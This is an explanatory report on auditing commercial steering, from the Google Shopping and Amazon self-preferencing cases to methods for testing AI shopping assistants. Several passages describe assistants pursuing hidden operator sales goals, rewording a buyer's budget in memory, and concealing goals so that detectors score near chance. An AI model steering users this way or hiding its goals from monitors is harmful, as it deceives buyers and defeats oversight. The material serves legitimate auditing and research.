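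Google lost most of its first appeal in 2021 and all of its second in 2024. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that whether a dominant company breaks competition law by treating its own products better than its rivals' depends on the circumstances. In this case, comparison services needed Google's traffic to attract both shops and shoppers, and they had no effective replacement for it. Users mostly looked at the first three to five results and assumed that the most visible ones were the most relevant. Given this, the court agreed that promoting one service while demoting the others was discrimination, not competition on the merits.

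The Commission did not have to prove that Google meant to harm anyone. According to the lower court's ruling, *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber, Extended Composition)*, bad intentions can count as evidence of an abuse but are neither necessary nor sufficient to prove one, and good intentions don't disprove it. The definition of steering used here also leaves out intent.

### Google's defences

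Google argued that the ranking reflected quality. It said its software compared the boxes with ordinary results by the same standards of relevance and showed a box at the very top for only 4% of product searches. The General Court answered that a rival's result could never appear in a box, however relevant it was, so the treatment depended on who owned the result.

The court also doubted that Google could have made a fair comparison. Google had prices and stock levels from the shops that supplied its own service, but it lacked this data for its rivals' listings and didn't know how the rivals ranked them. It relied partly on human raters, and acknowledged in one of its own documents that their collective opinion "likely differs from users at large". Internal documents can therefore show how far a company trusted its own measure of quality, even if they reveal no plot.

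Google's other main argument was that the boxes helped users. The Commission never disputed that pictures and prices are useful. But as the General Court pointed out, people who like the boxes don't necessarily want them filled only with Google's results. Visual Meta, a German company that intervened in the case, went further and argued that if the richer format is better for users, that is a reason to show rivals in it as well. The same reply works against many claims about the benefits of integration, because whether a feature is useful is a separate question from which company it should favor.

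The argument over experiments is the most instructive part of these cases for assistants. Google hid its later shopping boxes from one group of users and found that rivals gained little traffic. Microsoft had run a similar test on Bing in 2011 at the Commission's request, also with little effect. Google then compared pairs of countries, one with the boxes and one without. Traffic to the comparison site Twenga, for example, followed a similar trend in France, which had the boxes, and in Belgium, which lacked them for most of the period.

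The General Court rejected all this because each test removed the boxes and left the demotions in place. Some invented figures for a rival's daily visits illustrate the problem:

| | No boxes | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No demotion | 100 | 80 |
| Demotion | 20 | 15 |

Hiding the boxes while the demotion continues raises the rival's visits from 15 to 20, so the boxes appear to take 5 visits from the rival. That number is small because the demotion to page four has already left the rival with little traffic. Removing both practices would raise visits from 15 to 100.

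Google objected that the Commission had accepted the demotion algorithms as lawful in themselves, so their effects shouldn't count against it. The objection has some force. If the algorithms were sensible quality filters, the baseline could be a world where they also applied to Google's own service, rather than a world without them. Rivals would still appear low on the page, but Google would lose its exemption. The court held that the abuse was the combination of demoting rivals and favoring Google's own service, and that a company relying on a baseline had to remove both practices from it.

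An operator could make the same mistake in good faith if it tested its assistant by deleting the sales instruction from the system prompt but left a biased selection of stored preferences in place.

### Amazon's own products

Amazon raises a similar question, but the evidence is less conclusive. It sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and competes as a retailer with the independent sellers on its site. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon picks one offer for the Buy Box, the panel with the button most shoppers press.

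In December 2022 the European Commission closed two investigations after Amazon promised, among other things, to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer on a product page. Amazon also agreed to display a second offer for seven years if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. Because the investigations ended in commitments, the Commission never ruled on whether Amazon had broken the law.

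Economists have tried to test for bias by comparing Amazon's products with similar ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is

prominence = a + b × own + c × quality + error

where "own" is 1 for Amazon's products and 0 for everybody else's, and "quality" stands for things like price and customer ratings. If b is above zero, Amazon's products rank higher than their quality would predict.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension installed by shoppers to record what those shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products got.

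*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) reports weak self-preferencing in Amazon's search results in only one of eleven samples from three countries. In the others, the effect was either indistinguishable from zero or negative, meaning that independent sellers' products ranked higher than their attributes would justify. One possible reason is that Amazon earns a sizeable commission on those sales without the risk of making or stocking the goods.

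The results can differ because they depend on which products a study treats as similar. If Amazon's cables break less often, a fair ranking will look biased in a study that has no data on returns. A study can also miss real bias. If an Amazon cable has 10,000 reviews because favouritism kept it at the top of the page for years, a study that treats reviews as a sign of quality will count them as evidence that the cable deserves its rank. Neither study settles whether Amazon favours its brands in search, and the charge remains unproven.

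*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) looked beyond search results, at the related items that Amazon recommends on battery product pages. Amazon's own-brand batteries received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in unpaid ones. The comparison is clever because it uses Amazon's unpaid recommendations to measure relevance. But a brand that bought a lot of advertising would produce the same pattern, so to show self-preferencing, we would also need to know whether Amazon's brands paid as much for those slots as an outside brand would have.

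Another solution is to follow one product while the platform's interest in it changes. Chen and Tsai did this with the stockouts described earlier. They didn't need to account for everything that makes a product good, because the product stayed the same when Amazon ran out of it.

### The Digital Markets Act and AI assistants

Seven years passed between the first Google decision and the final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to work faster by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large platforms whose services the Commission has designated. Article 6(5) bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

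On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaching this article, as it announced in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in its app store. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* summarises the full decision, which covers services from flights and hotels to a game of solitaire that users can play on the results page. The Commission asked three things about each:

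1. Is it separate from the search engine itself?
2. Do other companies offer something similar that also appears in the results?
3. Does Google give its own version more prominence?

The Commission did not have to show that anyone lost traffic or money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that there was no evidence of harm and argued that services are similar only if users treat them as alternatives. The Commission replied that the DMA applies regardless of the effects on competition, and that it judges similarity by what a service does. Most of the traffic analysis in the 2017 case would be unnecessary under this test.

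Alphabet argued that a search engine may answer in any format, including direct answers. The Commission accepted that but held that a unit becomes a separate service once it lets users filter and compare offers in order to buy. It added that Google doesn't treat rivals equally if they must become its business partners to be equally visible. An assistant that recommended only the shops in its operator's checkout programme might face the same objection.

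Google had 60 days to comply, or until 21 September if counted from the day of the decision. It was already testing changes in July, and the Commission called some of them substantial progress. Rail, airline and hospitality associations were less satisfied, and wrote in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved.

Article 6(5) does not yet clearly cover AI assistants. The July decision leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers within Google Search, although Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and talks continue. PPC Land also reports that a Frankfurt court left open whether such summaries are part of a search engine. The separate Gemini assistant is further from being covered because it isn't among the eight designated Alphabet services listed in *Case DMA.100193* (2026).

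The Commission could change this under the DMA, which already has a category for virtual assistants and a definition of ranking that applies even when a service presents only one result. But so far it has mainly treated AI chatbots as newcomers that need help. Its page *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists chatbots with search functions among the services that may receive anonymised data from Google Search. Google told reporters in September that it had appealed against the data-sharing order.

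Even a designated assistant could steer users without breaking the ban on self-preferencing, which stops a gatekeeper from favouring its own products over similar ones. If the operator earns a commission on another company's headphones, the case would have to rest on the vaguer duty to rank fairly. Ordinary competition law is narrower still, since it requires a dominant position, and a shop with a chatbot rarely has one.

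### Applying the methods to an assistant

The methods from these cases carry over to assistants with some loss:

| Method | In the ranking cases | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hold quality fixed | Compare the platform's product with similar ones | Quality includes how well a product suits the user |
| Compare treatment | Check whether a rival could ever appear in the box | Rivals may drop out before the model writes anything |
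| Read internal documents | Find out how the company measured relevance | A ranker trained on sales may have a bias that no document mentions |
| Watch for a change of interest | Follow a product through a stockout | Outsiders seldom know when a sponsorship begins |

Anyone can see how rivals rank on a page of search results, but an assistant may name only one pair of headphones, so the user can't see which others it passed over. The closest precedent is Amazon's Buy Box, which features one seller's offer. Amazon's promise to show a second offer suggests a modest remedy, which is to have the assistant always name an alternative. But the operator would still choose the alternative, and could pick one that makes a sponsored pair look good.

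The Commission could also treat its 1.7 billion queries as repeated observations of much the same system, because people in Munich and Hamburg who searched for the same camera would see broadly similar pages, with the same company in the box. But an assistant's answers differ between users for both good and bad reasons, so investigators have to control the user's profile as well as the question, for example by using paired tests.

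The hardest problem is that a profile can supply a plausible reason for almost any choice. Google had to argue that its results were more relevant to people in general, and others could check that claim. An operator can say that this particular buyer likes well-made things. In the calculation used for Amazon, the user's needs become an extra term:

prominence = a + b × own + c × quality + d × fit + error

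Here "own" would mark any option that earns the operator money, and "fit" would measure how well the product suits the person on a scale of ten. Suppose each point of fit makes a recommendation 5 percentage points more likely. The buyer set a limit of €80, so the sponsored €180 pair scores 2 when judged by the buyer's own words. But the software has reworded the limit as "values quality", and the pair scores 8 when judged by the profile. The rewording therefore raises the chance of a recommendation by (8 − 2) × 5 = 30 percentage points. An investigator who takes fit from the profile will attribute all 30 to the buyer's taste and may find that b, the effect of "own", is zero.

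This is the same problem as the Amazon cable with 10,000 reviews, except that the operator writes the misleading evidence itself. The investigator therefore has to measure fit from what the user originally said. Even if the profile is accurate, the investigator still has to ask, as the General Court did about the boxes, whether the assistant would have given another company's headphones the same recommendation if they had suited the buyer equally well. The operator can't defend recommending the sponsored pair by citing a true reason if the assistant ignores that reason whenever it favours a rival.

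Competitors may be the first to notice a problem. The comparison sites could see their traffic from Google fall, and several joined the case against it. A headphone maker could likewise see its referrals from an assistant fall in the week that a rival signed a deal with the operator. The steering would be harder to detect if the operator targeted only the customers least likely to object, because the drop in referrals might then be small enough to be mistaken for a slow month.

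## Testing for steering from outside the company

A researcher outside the company can open accounts, talk to the assistant and read its replies, but can't see the system prompt, the ranker or the contracts with sponsors. With several hundred accounts, the researcher can still test whether a stored preference helps sponsored products more than similar products that nobody pays for, as it would if the operator were using profiles to steer choices. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that ordinary users can't check whether OpenAI has tweaked ChatGPT's answers to favour a product, because they lack the same access, and this is true of one person reading one answer.

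### Building the test

The researcher opens accounts in matched pairs, with the same age, language, subscription plan and location. To control location in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers connected their accounts through residential internet addresses in the United States, set the language and time zone to match, and checked that the browser did not reveal the computer's real location.

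In each pair of accounts, the two invented users then have the same conversations with the assistant, except that one mentions liking well-made things and the other mentions liking crosswords. This is a better comparison than having the second user mention no preference, because even irrelevant stored lines can change an answer.

A few days later, the researcher checks what the software has stored. Claude's memory files are complete, according to Anthropic, but ChatGPT's summary may omit details, so a researcher in Europe might also request a copy of each account's data. Some profiles will contain "values quality" instead of the planted remark, and some will contain nothing about it. The researcher should report results for all the accounts, and separately for those that stored the remark correctly. The operator's software may have reworded or lost the remark for commercial reasons, which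 is part of what the audit is meant to detect.

Next, the researcher asks each account which headphones to get, with memory on and with memory off, in random order and always in a new conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chat turns off both memory and ads, so either change could explain a different answer. Switching memory off in the settings is better, though it may still affect which ads the account gets. With memory off, the two accounts in a pair should get the same recommendations on average. If they don't, something other than memory differs between them, such as an experiment the company is running on some of its users.

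Testers can also switch memory on and off to check what companies say about their ads. For users whose ads are not supposed to depend on memories, as Pogorelec described, changing the setting should not change the ads.

For each reply, the researcher records which product the assistant recommends first, which others it lists, what reasons it gives and which important facts it leaves out, such as Brand Y's weak noise cancelling. The researcher has to list the important facts before anyone reads the replies, because otherwise it is easy to notice omissions only where they help a sponsor. The people who classify the replies shouldn't know which account a reply came from or which brand pays. Language models can do this work, but different models can classify the same replies very differently, as they did in the flight tests by Maier and colleagues.

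Finally, the researcher compares sponsored products with similar unsponsored ones, and so must know which products are sponsored. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for advertising in the outside tools that AI models can call, such as a shop's product search. They found 6,499 ads on 226 servers that offer such tools, but only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit label such as "Sponsored". Links were more informative, since 41.7% contained an affiliate code, which identifies whom the shop should pay for a sale. A researcher who relied on labels alone would count many paid products as unpaid, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are and could cause the audit to miss steering.

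### Substitutes for switching off the commercial goal

Suppose the assistant recommends Brand Y to 20% of accounts whose stored preferences include crosswords and 30% of accounts whose stored preferences include well-made things. An honest assistant might also recommend Brand Y more often to the second group, because the brand looks well made. Calculating the measure of steering defined earlier requires the same two rates from an assistant without the commercial goal, and an outsider can't switch that goal off.

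One substitute is a reference model, which gets the same profile and the same list of products but none of the operator's instructions. If a shop has built its assistant on a model that anyone can rent from the developer, the researcher can rent it too. The reference model should receive the remarks that the researcher planted, in their original words, because the operator's version may already be biased. With invented figures, the result might be:

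| | Likes crosswords | Likes well-made things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed assistant | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Reference model | 12% | 16% | 4 points |

The estimate of steering is the shop assistant's 10-point increase minus the reference model's 4-point increase, or 6 percentage points. The reference model's lower baseline rate for Brand Y cancels out. The estimate is wrong if the two models respond differently to the preference itself. For example, the shop's assistant might have gone up by 10 points even without a commercial goal. Several reference models would give some idea of the uncertainty. If three of them go up by 2, 4 and 7 points, the estimate lies between 3 and 8 points.

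The other substitute is a product whose sponsorship starts or ends. The researcher asks the same assistant the same question before and after the change, with and without the stored preference. This avoids relying on a different model, but other things may change at the same time. A brand often starts to advertise when it launches a new product or cuts a price, and either could give the assistant a legitimate reason to recommend it more. Testing a similar unsponsored product helps to detect changes in the assistant as a whole. A product launch is also a less likely explanation if Brand Y's recommendation rate rises when the payments begin and falls again when they stop.

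Outsiders seldom know the dates of individual deals, but changes in advertising rules are public. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had changed its ad rules four times since March. Someone who had been asking ChatGPT about savings accounts since the spring could have checked whether its answers changed once financial companies could advertise. This would fairly test OpenAI's (2026) statement that ChatGPT's answers remain "independent and unbiased". The test only works if the researcher is already collecting answers when the rules change, so the audit has to run continuously.

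The two substitutes fail for different reasons, so a result that appears with both is much more convincing than a result from either alone.

### How many conversations it takes

If the assistant's true rates for two kinds of account are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms: if there is no real difference, the test will report one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size in 80% of attempts. For a rise from 20% to 30%,

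n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

conversations in each group. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect. A rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 per group.

These numbers are enough to show that a preference changes the recommendations, which may be innocent. Adding a reference model means comparing four rates, and each has its own random error. If the reference model stayed at 20% for both profiles, the whole 10 points would remain, and detecting them would take

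n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 540

conversations in each of four groups. With the figures in the table, only 6 points remain after the subtraction, and the number rises to about 1,330 per group.

Half of those conversations are with the reference model, which needs no accounts, so the researcher can run it tens of thousands of times at little cost. This nearly eliminates the random error in its two rates, so about 810 conversations in each group of accounts are enough. However, if the reference model responds to preferences in its own way, extra runs can't correct for that.

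The formula assumes independent conversations, and ten questions to the same account are not independent. If the software stored the planted remark as "values quality", that wording can affect all ten answers. The assistant may also remember the earlier questions, so that by the tenth the profile includes an interest in headphones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of conversations by

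1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per account. The term ρ measures how alike one account's answers are, from 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different accounts to 1 if they are identical. With ten conversations per account and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the researcher needs about 810 conversations per group instead of 290, from roughly 80 accounts. Asking more often soon stops helping. At that value of ρ, one account can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 5 independent conversations, so each group needs at least 58 accounts however patient the researcher is.

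### The ads in ChatGPT

No published audit appears to test a deployed assistant's memory for steering in this way. The closest is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues say they know of no other audit of ads in a deployed chatbot.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the team set up 91 sock puppet accounts, which researchers create to observe how a system treats a certain kind of user. The accounts represented people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The team used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

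Accounts for neighbourhoods with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. For every additional $1,000 in median household income, the odds of an ad (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were multiplied by 0.98. This compounds, so over a difference of $50,000 the odds are multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If an account for a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 got an ad in 3% of its conversations, which is close to the study's overall rate, an account for a $90,000 neighbourhood would get one in about 1.1%. The published 0.98 is rounded, so the factor for $50,000 could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47.

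The team found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that the sample was too small to settle the question. Race and income differ only between accounts, so the test was limited by the number of accounts (91) rather than the number of conversations (127,000).

The study cannot show why poorer accounts got more ads. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the system may have assigned some audiences a higher value. Communicate Online also mentions differences in the conversations. The topic clearly matters a great deal. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, an analysis by a company that sells search marketing software, found ads for 26% of 50,006 commercial queries, about nine times the rate in the academic study.

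The study also does not measure steering through a profile. It counted ads and did not compare the advertised products with what ChatGPT would otherwise have recommended. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, so the findings provide no evidence either way about whether payments influenced those answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* points out that the major deployed systems keep ads visibly separate from answers, so an audit of labelled ads examines the part of the product where influence is easiest to see.

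Sock puppets also miss the ads that advertisers aim at people on uploaded customer lists, because a newly invented person is not on any shop's list. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI as saying that advertisers can also use such lists to adjust their bids.

### Lessons from TikTok and X

An audit of TikTok shows the risk of looking only at formal ads, the ones a platform is paid to show. EU law bars platforms from using profiling to choose ads for users they know to be minors. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created three pairs of accounts, each with one account for a minor and one for an adult with the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained advertising. They sorted the advertising into formal ads and videos that promote a brand without any payment to TikTok, whether or not the promotion is disclosed.

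Judged by its formal ads alone, TikTok appeared to be obeying the law, because the formal ads shown to minors had no detectable connection with their interests. But the other advertising shown to minors did match their interests, five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched the interests of adults. The match was strongest in videos with no disclosure.

TikTok earns nothing directly from those videos and may have been matching videos to interests, so this isn't evidence of steering. Three pairs is also a very small sample. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) reports a larger audit of 80,169 TikTok videos, 24,255 of them ads. To study income, its researchers varied the price of the device, which a platform may be able to detect even if the user never mentions money.

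Scripted accounts tend to behave simply and repetitively. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. The models selected which posts to like and whom to follow based on 14 personas, each a fixed description of a person's background and politics. Each persona had 80 accounts, randomly divided among a baseline version and versions with a different age, gender or location.

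The quantity they measured was

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is an outcome such as the share of political posts in the feed, E is its average, π is the persona's way of behaving, and s₀ and s₁ are two versions of what the platform can see, such as ages 25 and 55. Holding π fixed matters because older and younger people usually behave differently too, and an ordinary comparison of their feeds would mix the two causes. Any odd habits of the language model should cancel out, since it operates both accounts.

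In an audit of an assistant, s would be the stored preference. Agents would be useful for studying months of use, but a fixed script is better for testing a single recommendation, because as soon as two agents get different replies, they will write different messages, and their profiles will no longer differ in only one respect.

Changing a persona's age, gender or location mostly had no clear effect on the feed when averaged over all personas. The effects on individual personas varied in size and direction, and about twice as many were statistically significant as expected by chance. An operator that steers only tolerant buyers could likewise produce an average effect near zero. Testing 14 kinds of buyer separately, with two groups of 290 conversations for each kind, would take 8,120 conversations.

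### What the conversation alone reveals

A consumer agency reading complaints usually has only the conversation. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the conversation reveals, using replies from their experiments on customer-service assistants with a sales goal. They trained small language models as detectors on replies from the nine open-weight models, in cases where the operator had not told the assistant to hide its goal. They then tested the detectors on new scenarios, other models and other kinds of instruction.

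The detectors were fairly good at recognising exploitation. All the replies in this test pushed the customer towards an option, and half of them exploited the customer's situation to do so. The best detector distinguished the exploitative replies from the others with 83% accuracy when given the customer's message and the reply, and 79% when given only the reply. General-purpose models without special training averaged at most 62%.

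It was harder to tell whether an operator was behind the push, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that the detector scores a random push with an operator's goal behind it higher than a random push without one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Operator's instruction | Open-weight models | Closed models |
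|---|---|---|
| Pursue the goal | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Pursue the goal, which is company policy | 95.9% | 93.5% |
| Pursue the goal and earn points | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Pursue the goal, hide it and sound neutral | 61.2% | 53.3% |

People did little better with hidden goals. Two annotators who judged 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

When Jiang and colleagues trained the detectors on a mixture of all four instructions, the score for hidden goals in closed models rose from 53% to 84%, and the other scores fell by less than two points. The training has to include some form of concealment, because without it the score for hidden goals in open-weight models stayed at 59.5%. When the training combined open goals with two other disguises, writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts, the score for the neutral disguise rose to 81.7%. A detector can therefore learn something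 general about concealment, although it still does worse on a disguise it wasn't trained on.

A stored profile would make detection harder. In one test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the customer's personal statement with its opposite and kept the reply, choosing cases where this changed whether the reply was exploitative. A detector that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time, while one that read only the reply could do no better than chance. When a buyer types only "Which headphones should I get?", the personal facts are in the profile, so the auditor needs the profile too. With selective recall, even that may not be enough, because the detector has to notice a preference that the reply ignores rather than an exploitative sentence.

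These detectors are therefore more useful for deciding which assistants to investigate than for accusing an operator. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

### False alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of exploitative replies and 90% of the others. Among 10,000 replies, 100 of them exploitative, it flags 90 of those but also 990 harmless replies, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Somebody has to read the flagged replies before anyone contacts the operator. Flagging fewer replies risks missing more exploitation, and the detectors already missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of others. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because comforting and manipulative sentences often share most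 of their words.

Paired tests have a similar problem when the researcher tries many products. In 20 tests at the 5% level on products with no steering, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show it. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at that level takes about 550 conversations per group instead of 290. Researchers can use fewer conversations by treating the first round as a search for suspicious products, then repeating the test on new accounts for those products only.

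A real difference may still be unrelated to the operator's income. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants were unsure whether the chatbot mentioned a product because of its training data or because a company had paid, and a researcher reading the same reply could not tell either. The bias could also come from an outside tool. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the companies that run the tools often insert paid links themselves, so an assistant may pass on advertising from which its operator earns nothing. To check for this, the researcher can give the reference model the same search results as the deployed assistant, if the assistant displays them.

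### Changing products and terms of service

An audit with a thousand accounts takes weeks, and the operator may replace the model or rebuild the memory in that time. If the researcher sends the question from the accounts with a stored preference for crosswords in the first week and from the others in the third, an update in the second week will look like an effect of the preference. The researcher should therefore send the question from both accounts in a pair at the same time, and record the date and the model's name with every reply.

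Repeating a question under the same conditions shows how much the answers vary on their own. Pouryousef and colleagues sent each tool the same queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and measured how far the sets of ads overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For identical queries, the overlap averaged 0.94. It fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the purpose of the query changed, such as when an intention to buy was added. Both drops were far too large to be ordinary variation. An assistant's written answers probably vary more than a tool's list of ads, so repeating questions is even more important when testing assistants.

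Fake accounts and automated questions can break a company's terms of service. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake because the platform might otherwise treat those accounts differently. An operator that recognised test accounts could give them honest advice and continue to steer everybody else. But concealment also makes the research look more like fraud.

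Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic and cite an American ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr*, as permission to break a platform's terms for research. The case concerned criminal liability for computer hacking, so it would not stop a company from closing the researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract. The law also varies between countries.

Volunteers who use their own accounts avoid much of this risk. Each could ask an agreed question with memory on and then with memory off, and send the researcher both answers and a copy of their profile. The researcher couldn't assign preferences, so volunteers who like well-made things might differ from the others in other ways, and some volunteers would not want to share their profiles. But the profiles would come from months of real use, and some volunteers would be on the customer lists that advertisers upload.

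## Auditing with the company's own records

The operator can find out what the assistant would have recommended without a sponsor by deleting the sales instruction and running the same conversation again. A researcher outside the company has to estimate this. An auditor with the operator's records could run the same test and also trace how the user's profile affected the result.

### The records an auditor needs

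| Record | Question it would answer about the headphone buyer |
|---|---|
| Each profile entry, with the remark it came from and its earlier versions | Did "I can't spend more than €80" turn into "values quality", and when? |
| The entries the ranker considered, their scores and the ones it passed on | Did the €80 limit miss the cut, and by how much? |
| The system prompt, the ranking rule and the payments in force | Was a headphone maker paying at the time, and did anything change when it started? |
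| The model's version, the search results it received and its reply | Which other headphones could the model have named? |

The log has to contain the exact system prompt, because small differences in wording affect the model's replies. When Jiang and colleagues added a statement that management and the legal team had approved the goal as company policy, open-weight models pushed the goal in 62.5% of replies, up from 54.1%. Nobody could reproduce either result from a log entry that read only "promote Brand X".

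Companies also test new versions of their software on some users before releasing them to everyone. If an operator compared two rankers and kept the one that ignored users' budgets and earned more, the test results would be good evidence that the operator knew budgets were being ignored.

Wu and Bao propose also recording which sources contributed to each piece of a reply. This record would show when a sentence came from a sponsor's text, but it would not expose selective recall, because a complaint about Brand X that never reached the model would not be among those sources.

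### The replay test

Suppose an operator's log holds 1,000 recommendations, 300 of them for sponsored options. The auditor first reruns the conversations without changing anything. The count should again be close to 300. If it is 220, the log is missing something that affected the replies, and the later runs can't be trusted either. Otherwise, the auditor makes one more change in each run. All the figures are invented:

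| Run | Sponsored recommendations | Drop | Mechanism it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 300 | | |
| Commercial goal removed | 180 | 120 | The sales instruction |
| Omitted entries also restored | 140 | 40 | Selective recall |
| User's original words also put in place of the summary | 110 | 30 | Reframing |

The difference of 120 is the estimated effect of the goal. Because replies vary, the estimate has a margin of error. If the auditor runs each version once, the 95% margin is at most

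1.96 × √(1,000 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.82)) ≈ 37

recommendations either way, so the true effect probably lies between 83 and 157. Running each version 20 times and averaging reduces the margin to about 8. The repetition matters more for the last run, since a drop of 30 is barely distinguishable from chance if each version runs only once.

The sample should include questions on which the model has no clear favourite, because a commission may have the most influence when two products are about equally good. Jiang and colleagues left these questions out.

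The 120 includes sales that the instruction would have produced without any profile. To separate these, the auditor repeats the first two runs with irrelevant lines in place of the real profile. If the counts are 220 with the goal and 160 without it, the measure of steering through the profile is

(300 − 180) − (220 − 160) = 60

so the profile accounts for half of the goal's effect. This covers only the profile lines that the model actually received. The later runs test how the operator's software chose and worded them.

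To restore omitted entries, it is better to select the same number of entries again using a ranker with no commercial term than to give the model every entry. The full set would include many irrelevant entries, which can distort answers on their own. In the earlier example of biased ranking, setting the sponsor's weight to zero brings back the €80 limit and the complaint about Brand X. The auditor can work this out from the logged scores without running the model. A ranker trained on sales has no separate commercial term to delete, so the auditor would need a substitute trained only on relevance.

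The last two runs also correct innocent mistakes, so the auditor should check similar unsponsored products. If restoring the entries reduces recommendations of those products by the same proportion, poor memory is a more likely explanation than deliberate steering.

The order of the runs affects the result. Suppose the auditor restores the entries first, while the goal is still in place, and the count falls from 300 to 210. Removing the goal then brings it down to 140. In this order, selective recall accounts for 90 recommendations instead of 40. Both figures are correct, because a missing budget raises the count more when the model has a sales goal, and the auditor should report both. An auditor who removed only the goal would wrongly clear an operator that relied on selective recall alone.

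The test works best on the first reply that recommends a product. A different reply at that point would have led the buyer to write something else, so the logged messages after it no longer fit the conversation. The test measures recommendations, not purchases.

### Trained-in goals and missing records

If the developer has trained the goal into the model, an auditor with inside access can compare the model with the version from just before that training, which is a better baseline than an outsider would have. The auditor can also examine what the training rewarded. A shop that rents its model has neither the earlier version nor the training records, so the audit would also need the developer's cooperation. It has to happen before the developer retires the model.

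Logs can have gaps for legitimate reasons. When a ChatGPT user turns off chat history, OpenAI deletes what it remembered from past chats within 30 days, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out Smarter ChatGPT Memory With Dreaming*. People who do this are probably warier than average, so the remaining records may overstate how much steering the typical user encounters. Assistants that draw on connected apps create another gap. New America warns that when memory is spread across several services, it is hard even to identify what data anyone has collected.

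Operators could also leave out conversations on purpose. Volunteers could help detect this by giving the auditor copies of their own chats. If 5% of conversations were missing from the log at random, a sample of 100 volunteered chats would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of the missing ones.

### Registers, histories, separation and loyalty

Jiang and colleagues suggest a register of operators' commercial goals. The closest legal equivalent is the public archive of ads that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires from very large platforms and search engines. It must show who paid for each ad, when it ran and whether it targeted particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI should also have to publish the "context hints" that advertisers use to describe the conversations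 they want their ads to appear beside. She thinks OpenAI might contest this.

Even without the hints, the dates would help outside researchers run before-and-after tests. But an archive of ads doesn't include commissions on ordinary recommendations or a shop's profit margins on its own products. Even a full register of goals wouldn't show what the model did with them, and some models largely ignore such instructions. If a ranker had learned to ignore users' budgets, its operator might have no goal to register.

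Google's new page for Gemini keeps a record of changes to the profile, so part of a readable history already exists. Such a history would be more useful if memories could be checked against a log of original remarks, as Lam and colleagues propose. OpenAI at first did the opposite, explaining in its early announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". With a full history, the headphone buyer could see that "can't" had become "prefers", but not which lines reached the model. Few people would read through years of edits.

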